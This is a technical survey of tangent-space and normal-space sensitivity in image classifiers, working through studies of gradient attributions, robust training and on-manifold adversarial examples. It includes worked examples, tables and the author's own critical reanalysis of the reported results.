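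The filter also gives the chance level. For a random vector g, the average of gᵀf(H)g / ‖g‖² is tr f(H)/d, which LHSD estimates as k̂/d. The chance level uses the same cutoff as the measured fraction, so a direction that the filter counts as half tangent gets half weight in both. With m = 5 and K = 8, the measurement takes 45 products with H for one gradient, compared with 4d score evaluations for the singular vectors. A classifier with ten outputs takes 90, because k̂ is the same for every output and is computed only once.

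The Lanczos steps assume that H is symmetric, but the derivative of a trained score network is not exactly symmetric. Averaging each product Hv with Hᵀv fixes this and takes about twice the computation. To check whether the number of steps is sufficient, one could compute all the eigenvectors of the symmetrised matrix for a few small images and compare the resulting projection with the filtered one.

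## Splitting a classifier's gradient and reading the result

Given a tangent basis, splitting a classifier's gradient g takes one projection and one subtraction. The lengths of the two parts are harder to interpret. Depending on the tangent dimension k and the input dimension d, the same tangential fraction can come from a classifier that responds more to realistic variation than to noise, or from one that responds less.

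### What a fraction of 0.3 means

For the 1024-pixel digits with k = 10, a gradient with a tangential fraction of 0.3 has only 9 per cent of its squared length tangent to the manifold, but the squared sensitivity per direction is about 10 times larger along the manifold than off it.

The two numbers describe different kinds of small step. The most effective step of length ε along the manifold changes the output by 0.3ε, and the most effective one off it changes the output by 0.95ε, about three times as much. If the direction is instead chosen at random within the tangent or normal space, a tangent step typically changes the output by √(0.09/10) ε ≈ 0.095ε and a normal step by √(0.91/1014) ε ≈ 0.030ε, so the tangent step has about three times the effect.

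For a gradient with tangential fraction φ, the ratio of the two values per direction is

φ² / (1 − φ²) × (d − k) / k.

The table shows this ratio for a fraction of 0.3 in three settings, each of which appears in the experiments below.

| Dimensions | Chance level | Tangent value per direction ÷ normal value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 10, d = 1024 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| k = 144, d = 3072 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
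| k = 7168, d = 57,344 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the classifier is less sensitive along the manifold than a classifier with no preference would be, although its fraction is the same.

Averaging the fraction over inputs can also mislead. If half the gradients in a dataset have a fraction of 0 and the other half 0.6, the mean fraction is 0.3, but the mean squared fraction is 0.18, twice the square of the mean. Averaging the squared fractions and plotting their distribution is safer.

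The result also depends on which output is differentiated. Adding the same function c(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But if c is steep in normal directions, the gradient of each raw score has a large normal part and a low tangential fraction. c doesn't affect the gradient of the difference between two class scores, or the gradients of the probabilities.

### Two ways to obtain images with tangent spaces

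In their study of gradient-based explanations, Bordt and colleagues measured tangential fractions on six image datasets. They obtained the tangent spaces in two ways, which they call the generative and reconstructive approaches.

The generative approach replaces the whole dataset with samples from a VAE:

1. Train a VAE on the original images. For the MNIST digits they used a code of 10 numbers.
2. Pass the dataset through the VAE and train a labelling network to recover each original label from the code and the reconstructed image. On the test images it recovered 96 per cent of the labels.
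3. Draw new codes from the standard Gaussian, decode them into images and label them with this network. To remove unclear digits, they kept each sample with a probability equal to the square of the network's confidence in its label.
4. Differentiate the decoder at each code to get the tangent space.

The tangent spaces are exact because the samples fill the decoder's surface in all 10 directions. Bordt and colleagues called this dataset MNIST32. To produce the enlarged digits of MNIST256, they added an interpolation layer to the decoder.

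The drawback is that the classifier is trained only on VAE samples, not on real digits. A network labels the samples, and a rejection step removes many of the ambiguous ones. A small convolutional network reached over 99 per cent test accuracy on this dataset. The measured fractions describe a classifier trained on these cleaned-up samples, and one trained on scanned handwriting could behave differently. The approach also needs a VAE that generates realistic images from a short code, which Bordt and colleagues could not rely on for photographs or medical images.

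The reconstructive approach trains the classifier on reconstructions of the real images. This preserves the dataset's variety and labels, apart from detail that the autoencoder loses, but the tangent spaces are only estimates. The reconstructions lie on the decoder's surface but may not fill all its dimensions. For example, the autoencoder for retina photographs has a code of 6272 numbers. Changing one of them may produce an image that no camera would take, but the split would still count that direction as tangent.

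The table lists the datasets. The last column gives the approximate range of fractions plotted for four methods and a random baseline in the shorter 2023 version by Bordt and colleagues.

| Dataset | Approach | d | k | Chance level | Range of the plot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST32 | Generative | 1024 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.8 |
| MNIST256 | Generative | 65,536 | 10 | 0.012 | 0 to 0.3 |
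| EMNIST128 (handwritten characters) | Reconstructive | 16,384 | not given | unknown | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| CIFAR10 | Reconstructive | 3072 | 144 | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | Reconstructive | 57,344 | 7168 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Retina photographs (diabetic retinopathy) | Reconstructive | 150,528 | 6272 | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.6 |

In the X-ray row, Bordt and colleagues give the chance level as 0.20, but the dimensions they state give 0.35. If 0.35 is right, most of the plotted range lies below chance, and the X-ray classifier's gradient is probably not aligned with the manifold. They may have copied each grey image into three colour channels to suit a network pretrained on colour photographs, which would make d 172,032 and the chance level 0.20. But two thirds of the input directions would then be colour changes that cannot occur in a grey X-ray, so beating chance would be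 easier than on the other datasets.

### Gradients and attribution methods

An attribution method assigns each pixel a number meant to show how much it contributed to a prediction. Bordt and colleagues compared the raw gradient of the predicted class's score, before the softmax, with three methods built from it:

- SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the image.
- Input × Gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of its pixel.
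- Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a reference image, often a black one, to the input, and multiplies each entry by the change in its pixel.

They report that the raw gradient's mean fraction was well above chance on all six datasets, and that the three methods generally had higher fractions than the gradient. Input × Gradient had the highest fraction on MNIST32 and CIFAR10, and SmoothGrad had the highest on the characters, the X-rays and the retina photographs. They summarize the results by saying that all three methods beat the gradient on every dataset, but they also write that SmoothGrad did not on MNIST32. They repeated the MNIST32 experiment ten times with a new VAE, dataset and classifier each time. The ranking was the same in all but the last repetition, when no method seemed to improve on the gradient.

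They give mean fractions as numbers in only a few cases. On MNIST32, the mean fraction was 0.31 for the gradient and 0.40 for Input × Gradient. On the CIFAR10 images in their user study, it was 0.27 for the gradient and 0.43 for Input × Gradient. The chance level is 0.10 on MNIST32 and 0.22 on CIFAR10, so the gradient's similar fractions on the two datasets mean different things. For a gradient with exactly the mean fraction, the ratio of the two values per direction is about 11 on MNIST32 but only 1.6 on CIFAR10. The CIFAR10 figure is less certain because the study drew its images from a pool of 15 cases.

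Only the tangential fraction of the gradient itself is relevant to the network's sensitivity. An attribution method can have a higher fraction even if the network is no more sensitive along the manifold. Input × Gradient, for example, is not the derivative of the classifier's output. On digits with a black background, the multiplication sets nearly all background entries to zero. Small realistic changes to a digit rarely alter those pixels, so zeroing those entries raises the tangential fraction of almost any vector.

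Bordt and colleagues had a different question, which was whether people find attributions with higher fractions clearer. Thirty students compared pairs of images without being told what they showed:

- Given the tangent and normal parts of the same attribution, they chose the tangent part as more structured 580 times out of 600 and the normal part never. In the remaining cases they saw no difference.
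- Given two attributions for the same digit, with mean fractions of 0.32 and 0.38, they chose the one with the higher fraction 315 times and the other 143 times, again out of 600.
- On CIFAR10, they judged that Input × Gradient highlighted the object better than the gradient 217 times out of 300, and the reverse 36 times.

The first result is weak evidence about classifiers because, as Bordt and colleagues point out, even a random vector from the tangent space looks structured, since it shows a realistic change to the image. The students' choices therefore confirm that the VAE's tangent space contains recognisable changes, but the students would probably have made the same choices for an untrained classifier. The other two results are better evidence, although Input × Gradient also differs from the gradient in ways unrelated to the manifold.

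A similar problem appeared in a second test, the remove-and-retrain benchmark, which deletes the pixels that a method ranks as most important, retrains the classifier and measures how far its accuracy falls. On MNIST32, Input × Gradient did best among the attribution methods. Ranking pixels by how much of each one lies in the tangent space did even better, although this ranking doesn't use the classifier at all. Bordt and colleagues conclude that lying in the tangent space can only be a necessary condition for a good explanation, because an explanation must also depend on the model.

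### How training changes the fraction

Adversarial training had the largest effect on the fraction. It trains the classifier on images altered, within a fixed distance of the originals, to raise its loss as much as possible. On MNIST32 it raised the mean fraction from 0.31 to 0.68. At 0.68, 46 per cent of the squared gradient is tangent, and the squared sensitivity per direction is about 87 times larger along the manifold than off it. Bordt and colleagues also found increases on CIFAR10, the X-rays and the retina photographs, the three other datasets they tried.

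If the tangent part stayed the same length, the normal part must have shrunk to about a third of its original length. The rise could also come from a longer tangent part, or from both parts shrinking at different rates.

Bordt and colleagues also tracked the fraction during training on MNIST32. With random initial weights, it was at chance level. The gradient aligned with the manifold rapidly in the first steps, but the alignment then deteriorated as the network fitted the labels more closely, which did not happen with adversarial training.

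In another run they assigned the labels at random, and the gradients still became partly aligned. These labels contained no information about the images, so the alignment must have come from the images. This can happen in a linear model because each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a weighted sum of the training images, whatever the labels are. If the images lie in a flat subspace, so does every change to the weights, and the weights are the model's input gradient. A similar effect in the early layers of a deep network may explain the rapid initial alignment, but Bordt and colleagues did not test this.

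### Why accuracy does not align gradients

The decline in alignment shows that fitting the training data well does not ensure alignment. A theorem by Bordt and colleagues about maximum-margin classifiers shows that perfect test accuracy does not ensure it either. In the problem they constructed, the data lie on a closed curve, so k = 1. The curve follows the edges of a cube-like shape in d dimensions, with half its length parallel to the first axis and half perpendicular to it. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, x₁, and they leave out a thin slice around x₁ = 0 to create a gap between the classes.

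The classifier with the largest margin depends on x₁ alone and makes no errors. Its gradient is the same at every data point and points along the first axis. It is tangent to half of the curve, where the tangent fraction is 1, and normal to the other half, where the fraction is 0. Smoothing the corners changes this for only a very small share of the points. The mean fraction is about 0.5, far above the chance level for a curve in many dimensions, although the gradient is perpendicular to the manifold on half of the data. The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks, and a finite two-layer network trained on such a problem illustrates the result.

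The construction also shows that a large normal part is not necessarily a defect. On the perpendicular stretches, the classifier is sensitive to x₁ because x₁ determines the label, and no classifier could separate the classes with a wider margin.

Sometimes classes differ only in directions normal to the data manifold. Suppose that images of class A lie on the line x₂ = 0 and images of class B on the line x₂ = 1, each with a little noise. The best classifier uses only x₂, so its gradient is vertical and has a tangential fraction of 0 everywhere. A VAE trained on both classes might connect the two lines with a surface, because its codes come from one continuous Gaussian. The vertical direction would then be tangent to the learned surface, and the measured fraction for the same classifier could be close to 1. The fraction is therefore evidence about the classifier only if one knows whether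 the generative model joined the classes.

### Sensitivity on and off the manifold under robust training

Srinivas and Bordt approached the same question through noise. They call a function f ρ-off-manifold robust if the normal part of random noise accounts for at most a share ρ of the mean squared change that the whole noise vector causes:

E(f(x + P_N u) − f(x))² / E(f(x + u) − f(x))² ≤ ρ.

Here u is Gaussian noise and E is the average over many draws. For very small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately the dot product of u with the gradient g. The numerator is then proportional to ‖P_N g‖² and the denominator to ‖g‖², so the ratio ρ equals 1 − φ². A classifier is therefore robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold. If φ = 0.3, then ρ = 0.91, so the normal part of the noise causes 91 per cent of the change.

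Their experiments instead compare sensitivity per direction. On CIFAR-10, they used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image and projected a random vector onto the tangent or the normal space. They then moved the image in that direction, by the same distance in both cases, and measured how far the output vector moved. A classifier with k = 10, d = 1024 and a fraction of 0.3 would look fragile off the manifold under the definition but robust in this experiment.

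They trained ResNet18 networks, a standard image classifier, with four methods and varied the strength of each:

- Gradient norm regularisation adds λ‖g‖² to the loss, where λ sets the strength.
- A smoothness penalty adds λ times the squared change in output under Gaussian noise.
- Randomised smoothing trains on noisy images.
- Adversarial training uses altered images, as on MNIST32.

None of these methods distinguishes tangent from normal directions, but Srinivas and Bordt expect them to affect the two differently. The gradient penalty splits into a tangent and a normal penalty, and the labels constrain only the tangent part. Reducing the tangent part makes it harder for the network to tell the training images apart, while reducing the normal part does not. The network's sensitivity in normal directions should therefore fall first. This argument assumes that a network can adjust the two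 parts independently, and Srinivas and Bordt acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

The results matched this prediction for every method. The paper identifies three regimes that appear as the strength increases, and names the middle one after the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is the best possible because it uses the true probability of each class.

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy |
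| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak robustness | Higher than along it, falling | Roughly constant | High |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than along it | Roughly constant | High |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Drops sharply |

Tangent sensitivity stayed roughly constant in the first two regimes, which suggests that adversarial training raised the fractions on CIFAR10 mainly by shrinking the normal part of the gradient. In the third regime, low normal sensitivity is no longer a good sign, because the classifier has stopped responding to the images.

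Srinivas and Bordt found that networks with little or no regularisation, the first regime, were more sensitive off the manifold than on it. This conflicts with the earlier CIFAR-10 result, where a fraction of 0.27 with k = 144 meant that the classifier was more sensitive per direction along the manifold. The earlier experiment used a different network and autoencoder, trained the classifier on reconstructed images and split the gradient of one raw class score. The later one used finite steps and, going by its notation, class probabilities. Nobody has repeated one experiment with the other's settings, so it's unclear which difference explains the conflict and whether ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are more sensitive on or off the manifold.

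### The score as a reference for the gradient

Srinivas and Bordt also wanted to know whether the gradients of robust networks resemble those of the best possible classifier. By Bayes' rule, for equally common classes, its gradient is

∇ log p(y = i | x) = ∇ log p(x | y = i) − Σⱼ p(y = j | x) ∇ log p(x | y = j).

The gradients on the right are the scores of the individual classes. The weights p(y = j | x) add up to 1, so any part that all the scores share cancels. If all classes lie on the same manifold and their densities fall off at the same rate away from it, the normal parts of their scores are equal and cancel, which leaves a tangent vector. With the two parallel lines, the classes lie on different manifolds, so the normal parts don't cancel.

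Tangent variation unrelated to the label also cancels. If the background of a photograph is independent of whether it shows a cat or a dog, the best classifier doesn't respond to it, although backgrounds vary along the manifold. Srinivas and Bordt therefore distinguish the data manifold from a smaller signal manifold, which contains only the variation that matters for the label. To test this, they placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary classifier was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive to noise on the letter. Dividing by k to get the sensitivity per direction averages over all tangent directions, including the many that a good classifier should ignore.

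Since nobody knows the best classifier for photographs, they used a diffusion model's score as a stand-in for its gradient. They evaluated the score at the clean image, with σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 1.2 for ImageNet images of 64 × 64 pixels. The score there can serve as a reference for a tangent gradient because a clean image is already on the manifold, whereas at low noise the score at a noisy point is almost perpendicular to it. On a flat manifold, the score at a clean point is entirely tangent and points towards denser data. In the earlier example of a line in three dimensions, the score at the clean point (1, 0, 0) was (−0.99, 0, 0).

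They compared the score with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, which measures how differently a pretrained image network responds to two images. They summed the gradients of all class scores when the diffusion model was trained without labels, and used the gradient of the predicted class when it was trained with them. On CIFAR-10, similarity rose with the strength of robust training up to an intermediate level, then fell. The networks with gradients most similar to the score were accurate and less sensitive off the manifold than on it. On the 64 × 64 ImageNet images, similarity and accuracy also declined when adversarial training was too strong.

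LPIPS measures how similar two images look to people, so a high similarity doesn't give the angle between two vectors or the share of the gradient that is tangent to the manifold. Srinivas and Bordt also chose the noise levels at which the score looked best, before comparing it with any gradient. The score of one class still includes background variation that cancels in the best classifier's gradient. They acknowledge that the score is only an approximate reference.

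### Splits with a diffusion model's directions

Srinivas and Bordt took tangent directions only from the autoencoder, although they also had a diffusion model for the same images. Multiplying each gradient by the Jacobian of the diffusion model's denoiser would have given a second estimate of the gradient's tangent part. Comparing the two estimates would have shown how much the three regimes depend on the autoencoder.

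A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that use directions from a diffusion model to measure a trained classifier's on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity, but the search was too short to rule them out. Several do something similar. Zhang and colleagues project the gradient of CLIP onto tangent directions from a diffusion sampler, but they use the result to edit images and do not report a tangential fraction. *Landing with the Score* uses the denoiser's Jacobian to keep an optimisation on the manifold, and Saito and Matsubara use the score's Jacobian to measure distances.

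Kwon and colleagues use an implicit classifier. The score with a text prompt minus the score without it approximates the gradient of log p(prompt | image), by Bayes' rule as above. Both scores come from the diffusion model, so if we split their difference with that model's directions, we would learn about the model itself and not about a separately trained classifier.

*MaDeL* (October 2026) trains a single encoder instead of estimating tangents from a pretrained diffusion model. The encoder has two groups of features, one for predicting the clean input and the other for predicting the added noise. For data on a flat manifold, the first task weights a direction with variance λ by λ/(λ + σ²), which is the eigenvalue of a diffusion model's denoiser in that direction at noise level σ. The first group of features should therefore respond to the tangent directions that a diffusion model would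 rank highest at that noise level. The number of features limits how many directions the encoder can represent, and one has to choose it without knowing k.

The features serve as a training loss for generative models, and the paper doesn't split any classifier's gradient. It does test them on a helix in 513 dimensions, where the tangent direction is known. For the first group of features, the squared sensitivity along the helix was 16 to 45 times the total in normal directions, depending on the noise in the test points. For the second group, the ratio was 0.02 to 0.04, which the paper presents as confirmation that these features respond to normal directions.

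The second result is weaker than it looks. The helix has one tangent direction and 512 normal ones, so an encoder equally sensitive in all directions would have a tangent-to-normal ratio of squared sensitivity of 1/512, or about 0.002. If the reported ratio counts all 512 normal directions, the squared sensitivity of the features meant to detect normal changes is 10 to 20 times higher along the tangent than along a typical normal direction. Nearly all their squared sensitivity is still to normal changes, so they are useful for penalising unrealistic outputs. They would need a stricter test before being used to estimate the normal space for splitting a classifier's gradient.

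## Measuring sensitivity with larger steps along the learned manifold

A gradient predicts how a classifier's output changes over a very small step. For a visible change, such as a clear thickening of a digit's stroke, this prediction can fail for two reasons. The gradient may change along the way. For example, a classifier that is nearly certain of its answer can have almost no gradient at an image and still switch class a short distance away. The manifold also bends, so a long straight step in a tangent direction leaves it.

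On the trough G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁²), raising z₁ by 0.5 from the code (1, 0) gives the decoded point (1.5, 0, 2.25). The tangent plane at the starting point gives (1.5, 0, 2), which is 0.25 away. For a step of 0.1 the gap is only 0.01, because the gap is the square of the step. Over the longer step, the network f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ rises by 2.75, while the linear estimate from its gradient and the tangent plane is 2.5.

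To stay on the learned manifold, one adds a step ζ to the latent code z and compares the classifier's outputs at G(z + ζ) and G(z). Random steps show the typical response, but most studies search for the most harmful step to find the worst response. They count how often the search finds an adversarial example, an image altered so that the classifier mislabels it.

Long steps raise a problem that gradients don't, because a long enough step turns a 5 into a 6, and a good classifier should then change its answer.

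### A dataset with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known. They took the letters A to J from 1000 Google fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them to make 28 × 28 pixel images. The dataset has 960,000 training and 40,000 test images. The program that produces the images is differentiable, so it works as a perfect decoder. Its latent variables are the font, the letter and six numbers for the transformation. With the font and letter fixed, k = 6 and d = 784.

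They had to learn the manifold for three real datasets: EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. The CelebA task was to tell male from female faces. They trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so that a latent step would be unlikely to produce an image of another class. A VAE-GAN is a VAE whose decoder also has to fool a GAN's discriminator, and each one had a 10-dimensional latent code.

Their search for an on-manifold adversarial example works as follows:

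1. Encode the test image x as a code z.
2. Look for the step ζ that most increases the classifier's loss at G(z + ζ), with every entry of ζ between −0.3 and 0.3. For the learned decoders, every entry of z + ζ must also lie between −2 and 2, where most codes from a standard Gaussian lie.
3. Stop when the predicted class changes, or after 40 gradient steps.

The success rate is the share of correctly classified test images for which the search finds an error. For comparison, the same kind of search runs directly on the pixels, changing each by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

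On-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they looked different. The latent search removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, while the pixel search produced patterns that looked like random noise.

### Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold

To measure how far an ordinary adversarial example on FONTS is from the manifold, Stutz and colleagues searched over the six transformation numbers for the closest image on the manifold. This was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the full length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. On EMNIST they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours and found the same. The on-manifold examples were clearly closer to that space than the ordinary ones.

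This result shows that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but not that the classifier is more sensitive per direction off the manifold than along it. A random perturbation would also be almost perpendicular to the manifold. With 6 tangent directions out of 784, it would have 99.6 per cent of its length in the normal space, and with 50 it would have about 97 per cent.

Stutz and colleagues also argue that if the classifier's loss is constant on the manifold near x, the gradient of the loss has no tangential component, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold. But the latent search finds errors near some images, so the loss there can be constant on the manifold only very close to the image. For these images, a tangential fraction near zero would hide a sensitivity that a longer step reveals.

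### On-manifold errors follow the test error

Stutz and colleagues trained five classifiers for each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold search both fell. This relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where they say the VAE-GAN's adversarial examples were not close enough to real errors. The relationship also held for other network architectures and attacks. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, because an on-manifold adversarial example is a possible data point that the classifier gets wrong.

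The success rate of the pixel search hardly changed as the test error fell. They conclude that ordinary robustness is independent of generalisation when only the amount of training data varies, so a more accurate network need not be less robust. For fully connected networks the pixel search succeeded almost every time, and a rate so close to its ceiling can't show whether some networks are more fragile than others. On CelebA they also measured the average size of the perturbation, which has no such ceiling, and reached the same conclusion.

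Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples were the exception, because their robustness did vary with test error. On FONTS, they needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many training images as normally trained networks to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the extra task of learning off-manifold noise patterns.

### The true decoder and the learned ones

If on-manifold errors are test errors, training on them should improve accuracy. Stutz and colleagues therefore replaced half of each training batch with images from the latent search. This considerably reduced test error on FONTS with the true decoder, especially when there were few training images. Most of the benefit remained with the learned VAE-GANs.

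The two decoders produced different changes, however. The true decoder's adversarial examples were shifted, sheared or rotated letters. The learned decoder's changes were subtler, often affecting a letter's boldness or small details, and some results, such as a misshapen A, were not on the true manifold. One likely reason is that the true manifold has a separate six-dimensional piece for every font, whereas the VAE-GAN has to fit all the fonts of a letter into one continuous ten-dimensional space, so it can move between fonts and the true decoder can't. A similar training benefit therefore doesn't show that the two decoders have the same tangent spaces. FONTS would allow a direct comparison of the tangent spaces, but Stutz and colleagues did not make one.

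The benefit of on-manifold training shrank as the data became harder to model. It was significant on EMNIST but diminished on Fashion-MNIST and on CelebA, where most of the on-manifold examples were not very realistic. Using the six known transformations instead of a learned decoder restored the benefit on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which suggests that the VAE-GANs caused the decline, not on-manifold training itself.

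They also tried a single VAE-GAN for all classes. Even with the latent bound reduced to 0.1, some steps crossed into another class, and training on the resulting examples with their original labels slightly lowered accuracy on FONTS and EMNIST.

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports a similar advantage for latent steps in detectors of AI-generated images. It compares training on changes to the generator's starting noise with training on pixel perturbations of several sizes. Both helped detectors generalise, but the latent changes helped considerably more. The generator here is like the true decoder on FONTS, since it produced the fake images.

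### Comparing a latent step with a pixel step

Stutz and colleagues used 0.3 as both their latent bound and their pixel bound, but the two are in different units. A bound of 0.3 on each of 784 pixels allows a step of length up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 in input space. The same bound on 10 latent numbers allows a latent step of length up to 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95, while a typical code has a length of about 3.2. How far the image moves depends on how much the decoder stretches latent space around that code. On the trough, a latent step of 0.5 moves the data point by 0.56 starting at z₁ = 0 and by 1.35 starting at z₁ = 1. *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness* criticises the latent search because it doesn't limit the distance in input space.

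A fair comparison with off-manifold steps has to match that distance:

1. Choose a latent step ζ and compute its length in input space, r = ‖G(z + ζ) − G(z)‖.
2. Measure how much the classifier's output changes between G(z) and G(z + ζ).
3. Move from G(z) by the same length r in a normal direction and measure the change again.
4. Repeat this for many steps and several values of r.

A search for the worst step should likewise limit r instead of the size of ζ. For small steps, this limit is approximately ζᵀJ_GᵀJ_G ζ ≤ r². Both searches must measure length in the same way, because limiting the largest pixel change allows different steps than limiting the total length. Srinivas and Bordt matched the lengths of their steps but moved in straight lines.

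The comparison starts from G(z) instead of the real image x so that reconstruction error doesn't count as part of the step. Adding the change to the real image, giving x + G(z + ζ) − G(z), also avoids this problem. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds differences between decoded points to an image to give an attacker more room, since the sum can vary in up to 2k dimensions instead of k. For measurement, z would stay fixed at the code of x, so the step would still have only k dimensions. On the trough, the input (1.2, 0, 0.9) is 0.22 from the surface. Adding the change from z₁ = 1 to z₁ = 1.5 gives (1.7, 0, 2.15), which is also 0.22 from the surface, although on a strongly curved surface the new point could be further away than the original.

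A latent bound is still informative because, like the latent gradient, it measures the response to typical variation, while a bound on r measures the response per unit of distance.

Equal distances in pixels don't guarantee equally visible changes either. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) compares paths between images from StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates detailed photographs. Straight lines in latent space gave unnatural images midway, and paths that minimised pixel differences gave incoherent blends. Paths that minimised distance in the features of an adversarially trained classifier were smooth. But when those feature distances are used to measure another classifier's sensitivity, the result also depends on what the adversarially trained classifier responds to.

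### Generator-based and eigenspace attacks

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, repeated the comparison of pixel and latent attacks on larger datasets. They limited latent steps to 1 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet, based on the quality of the resulting images. The table shows the percentage of images a classifier still got right.

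| Dataset and training | Clean images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, standard | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| MNIST, on pixel attacks | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| MNIST, on latent attacks | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, on pixel attacks | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, on latent attacks | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet, standard | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
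| ImageNet, on pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| ImageNet, on latent attacks | 78.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 |

Training on one kind of attack gives little protection against the other. This result doesn't depend on how the two step sizes compare, because it only compares models under the same attack. Training on both kinds worked better. On CIFAR-10 it gave 49.8 per cent accuracy against pixel attacks and 28.5 per cent against latent ones, so robustness to one doesn't rule out robustness to the other.

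Xiao and colleagues also conclude that latent attacks are stronger than pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This conclusion compares results across a row of their table, so it depends on the limits they set separately for the two kinds of attack. It also depends on image quality. Their CIFAR-10 VAE was weak, and even small latent steps blurred the images, so the classifier may have failed because of the blur. The table has no column for reconstructions without a latent step, which would separate the effect of the blur from that of the attack. The blur may also explain why training on latent attacks lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it on ImageNet, where the generator was better.

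Their second attack avoids the problem of units. For each class, they compute the covariance matrix of the training images and keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions in which images of that class vary most. The search moves the image only along these directions. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular unit vectors, a step has the same length in these coordinates as in input space. For comparison, they run the same search along the directions in which the images vary least.

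A standard CIFAR-10 classifier kept 12 per cent accuracy when the attack could use the 500 directions of most variation, and 22 per cent when it could use the 500 of least variation. Both attacks had the same number of directions and the same limit on perturbation length, so the classifier was more vulnerable along the directions in which real images vary. This agrees with Bordt and colleagues' finding that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is more sensitive per direction along the manifold, rather than with Srinivas and Bordt's opposite finding. But the 500 directions of most variation are the same for every image in a class, so they only roughly approximate the tangent space.

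For an adversarially trained classifier and 1000 directions, the two accuracies were 58.7 and 66.4 per cent. The paper gives the lower one for the directions of least variation, which contradicts its conclusion, so the labels are probably swapped.

A simple model with Gaussian data shows why ordinary attacks can still favour directions normal to the manifold. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which divides the squared distance in each direction by the data's variance in that direction. The variance is zero in normal directions, so even a tiny step makes the loss infinite. An attack of fixed length will therefore leave the manifold, although steps along it also raise the loss. A trained network doesn't have this loss, so the model explains the tendency but can't predict its size.

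### Errors do not split as gradients do

The squared norm of a gradient splits exactly into a tangent and a normal part. The errors that longer steps cause do not. *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness* studies this for two classes, with four kinds of risk:

- The standard risk is the probability that the classifier gets a data point wrong.
- The adversarial risk is the probability that some point within distance ε of a data point, in any direction, is misclassified.
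- The in-manifold risk counts only misclassified points that are on the manifold.
- The normal risk counts only those that a step perpendicular to the manifold can reach.

The adversarial risk is at least as large as the in-manifold and the normal risk, since it allows every step that they allow. The paper also proves an upper bound, for smooth manifolds and small enough ε:

adversarial risk(ε) ≤ standard risk + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + nearby-normal risk.

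To see where the terms come from, suppose that x is correctly classified and that x′ is a misclassified point within ε of it. Let x″ be the point on the manifold closest to x′. Since x is also on the manifold, x″ is within ε of x′ and therefore within 2ε of x. If the classifier gets x″ wrong, x″ is an in-manifold error within 2ε. If the classifier gets x″ right, then x″ has a misclassified point in its normal direction, and the nearby-normal risk covers the case where x itself has none.

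The extra term can account for the whole adversarial risk. Suppose the data fill a line segment in the plane and all have the same label. The classifier is correct on the segment and in a band around it, so the standard and in-manifold risks are zero. The band is wide except at many narrow notches, where it reaches only ε/2 above and below the segment. As the notches become narrower and more numerous, they cover a vanishing share of the segment, so the normal risk goes to zero. But every data point is close to a notch, and a step slightly sideways and then out through the notch reaches a misclassified point within ε, so the adversarial risk is 1. Measuring tangent steps and normal steps separately would detect almost none of this risk.

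If the normal risk is exactly zero, the extra term disappears, and the adversarial risk is at most the standard risk plus the in-manifold risk at 2ε. The paper therefore suggests training against normal perturbations, which could improve robustness without reducing accuracy.

To test the bound on images, the paper uses tangent-normal adversarial regularisation (Yu et al., 2019). This method represents the manifold with an autoencoder and finds the tangent direction that affects the classifier most. It does this with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix until the strongest direction dominates, and conjugate gradients, which solve linear equations without inverting a matrix. The search then moves along this direction up to a fixed length in input space, which avoids measuring the step in latent units. The paper extends the method to normal perturbations by drawing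 many normal directions in turn and searching along each one.

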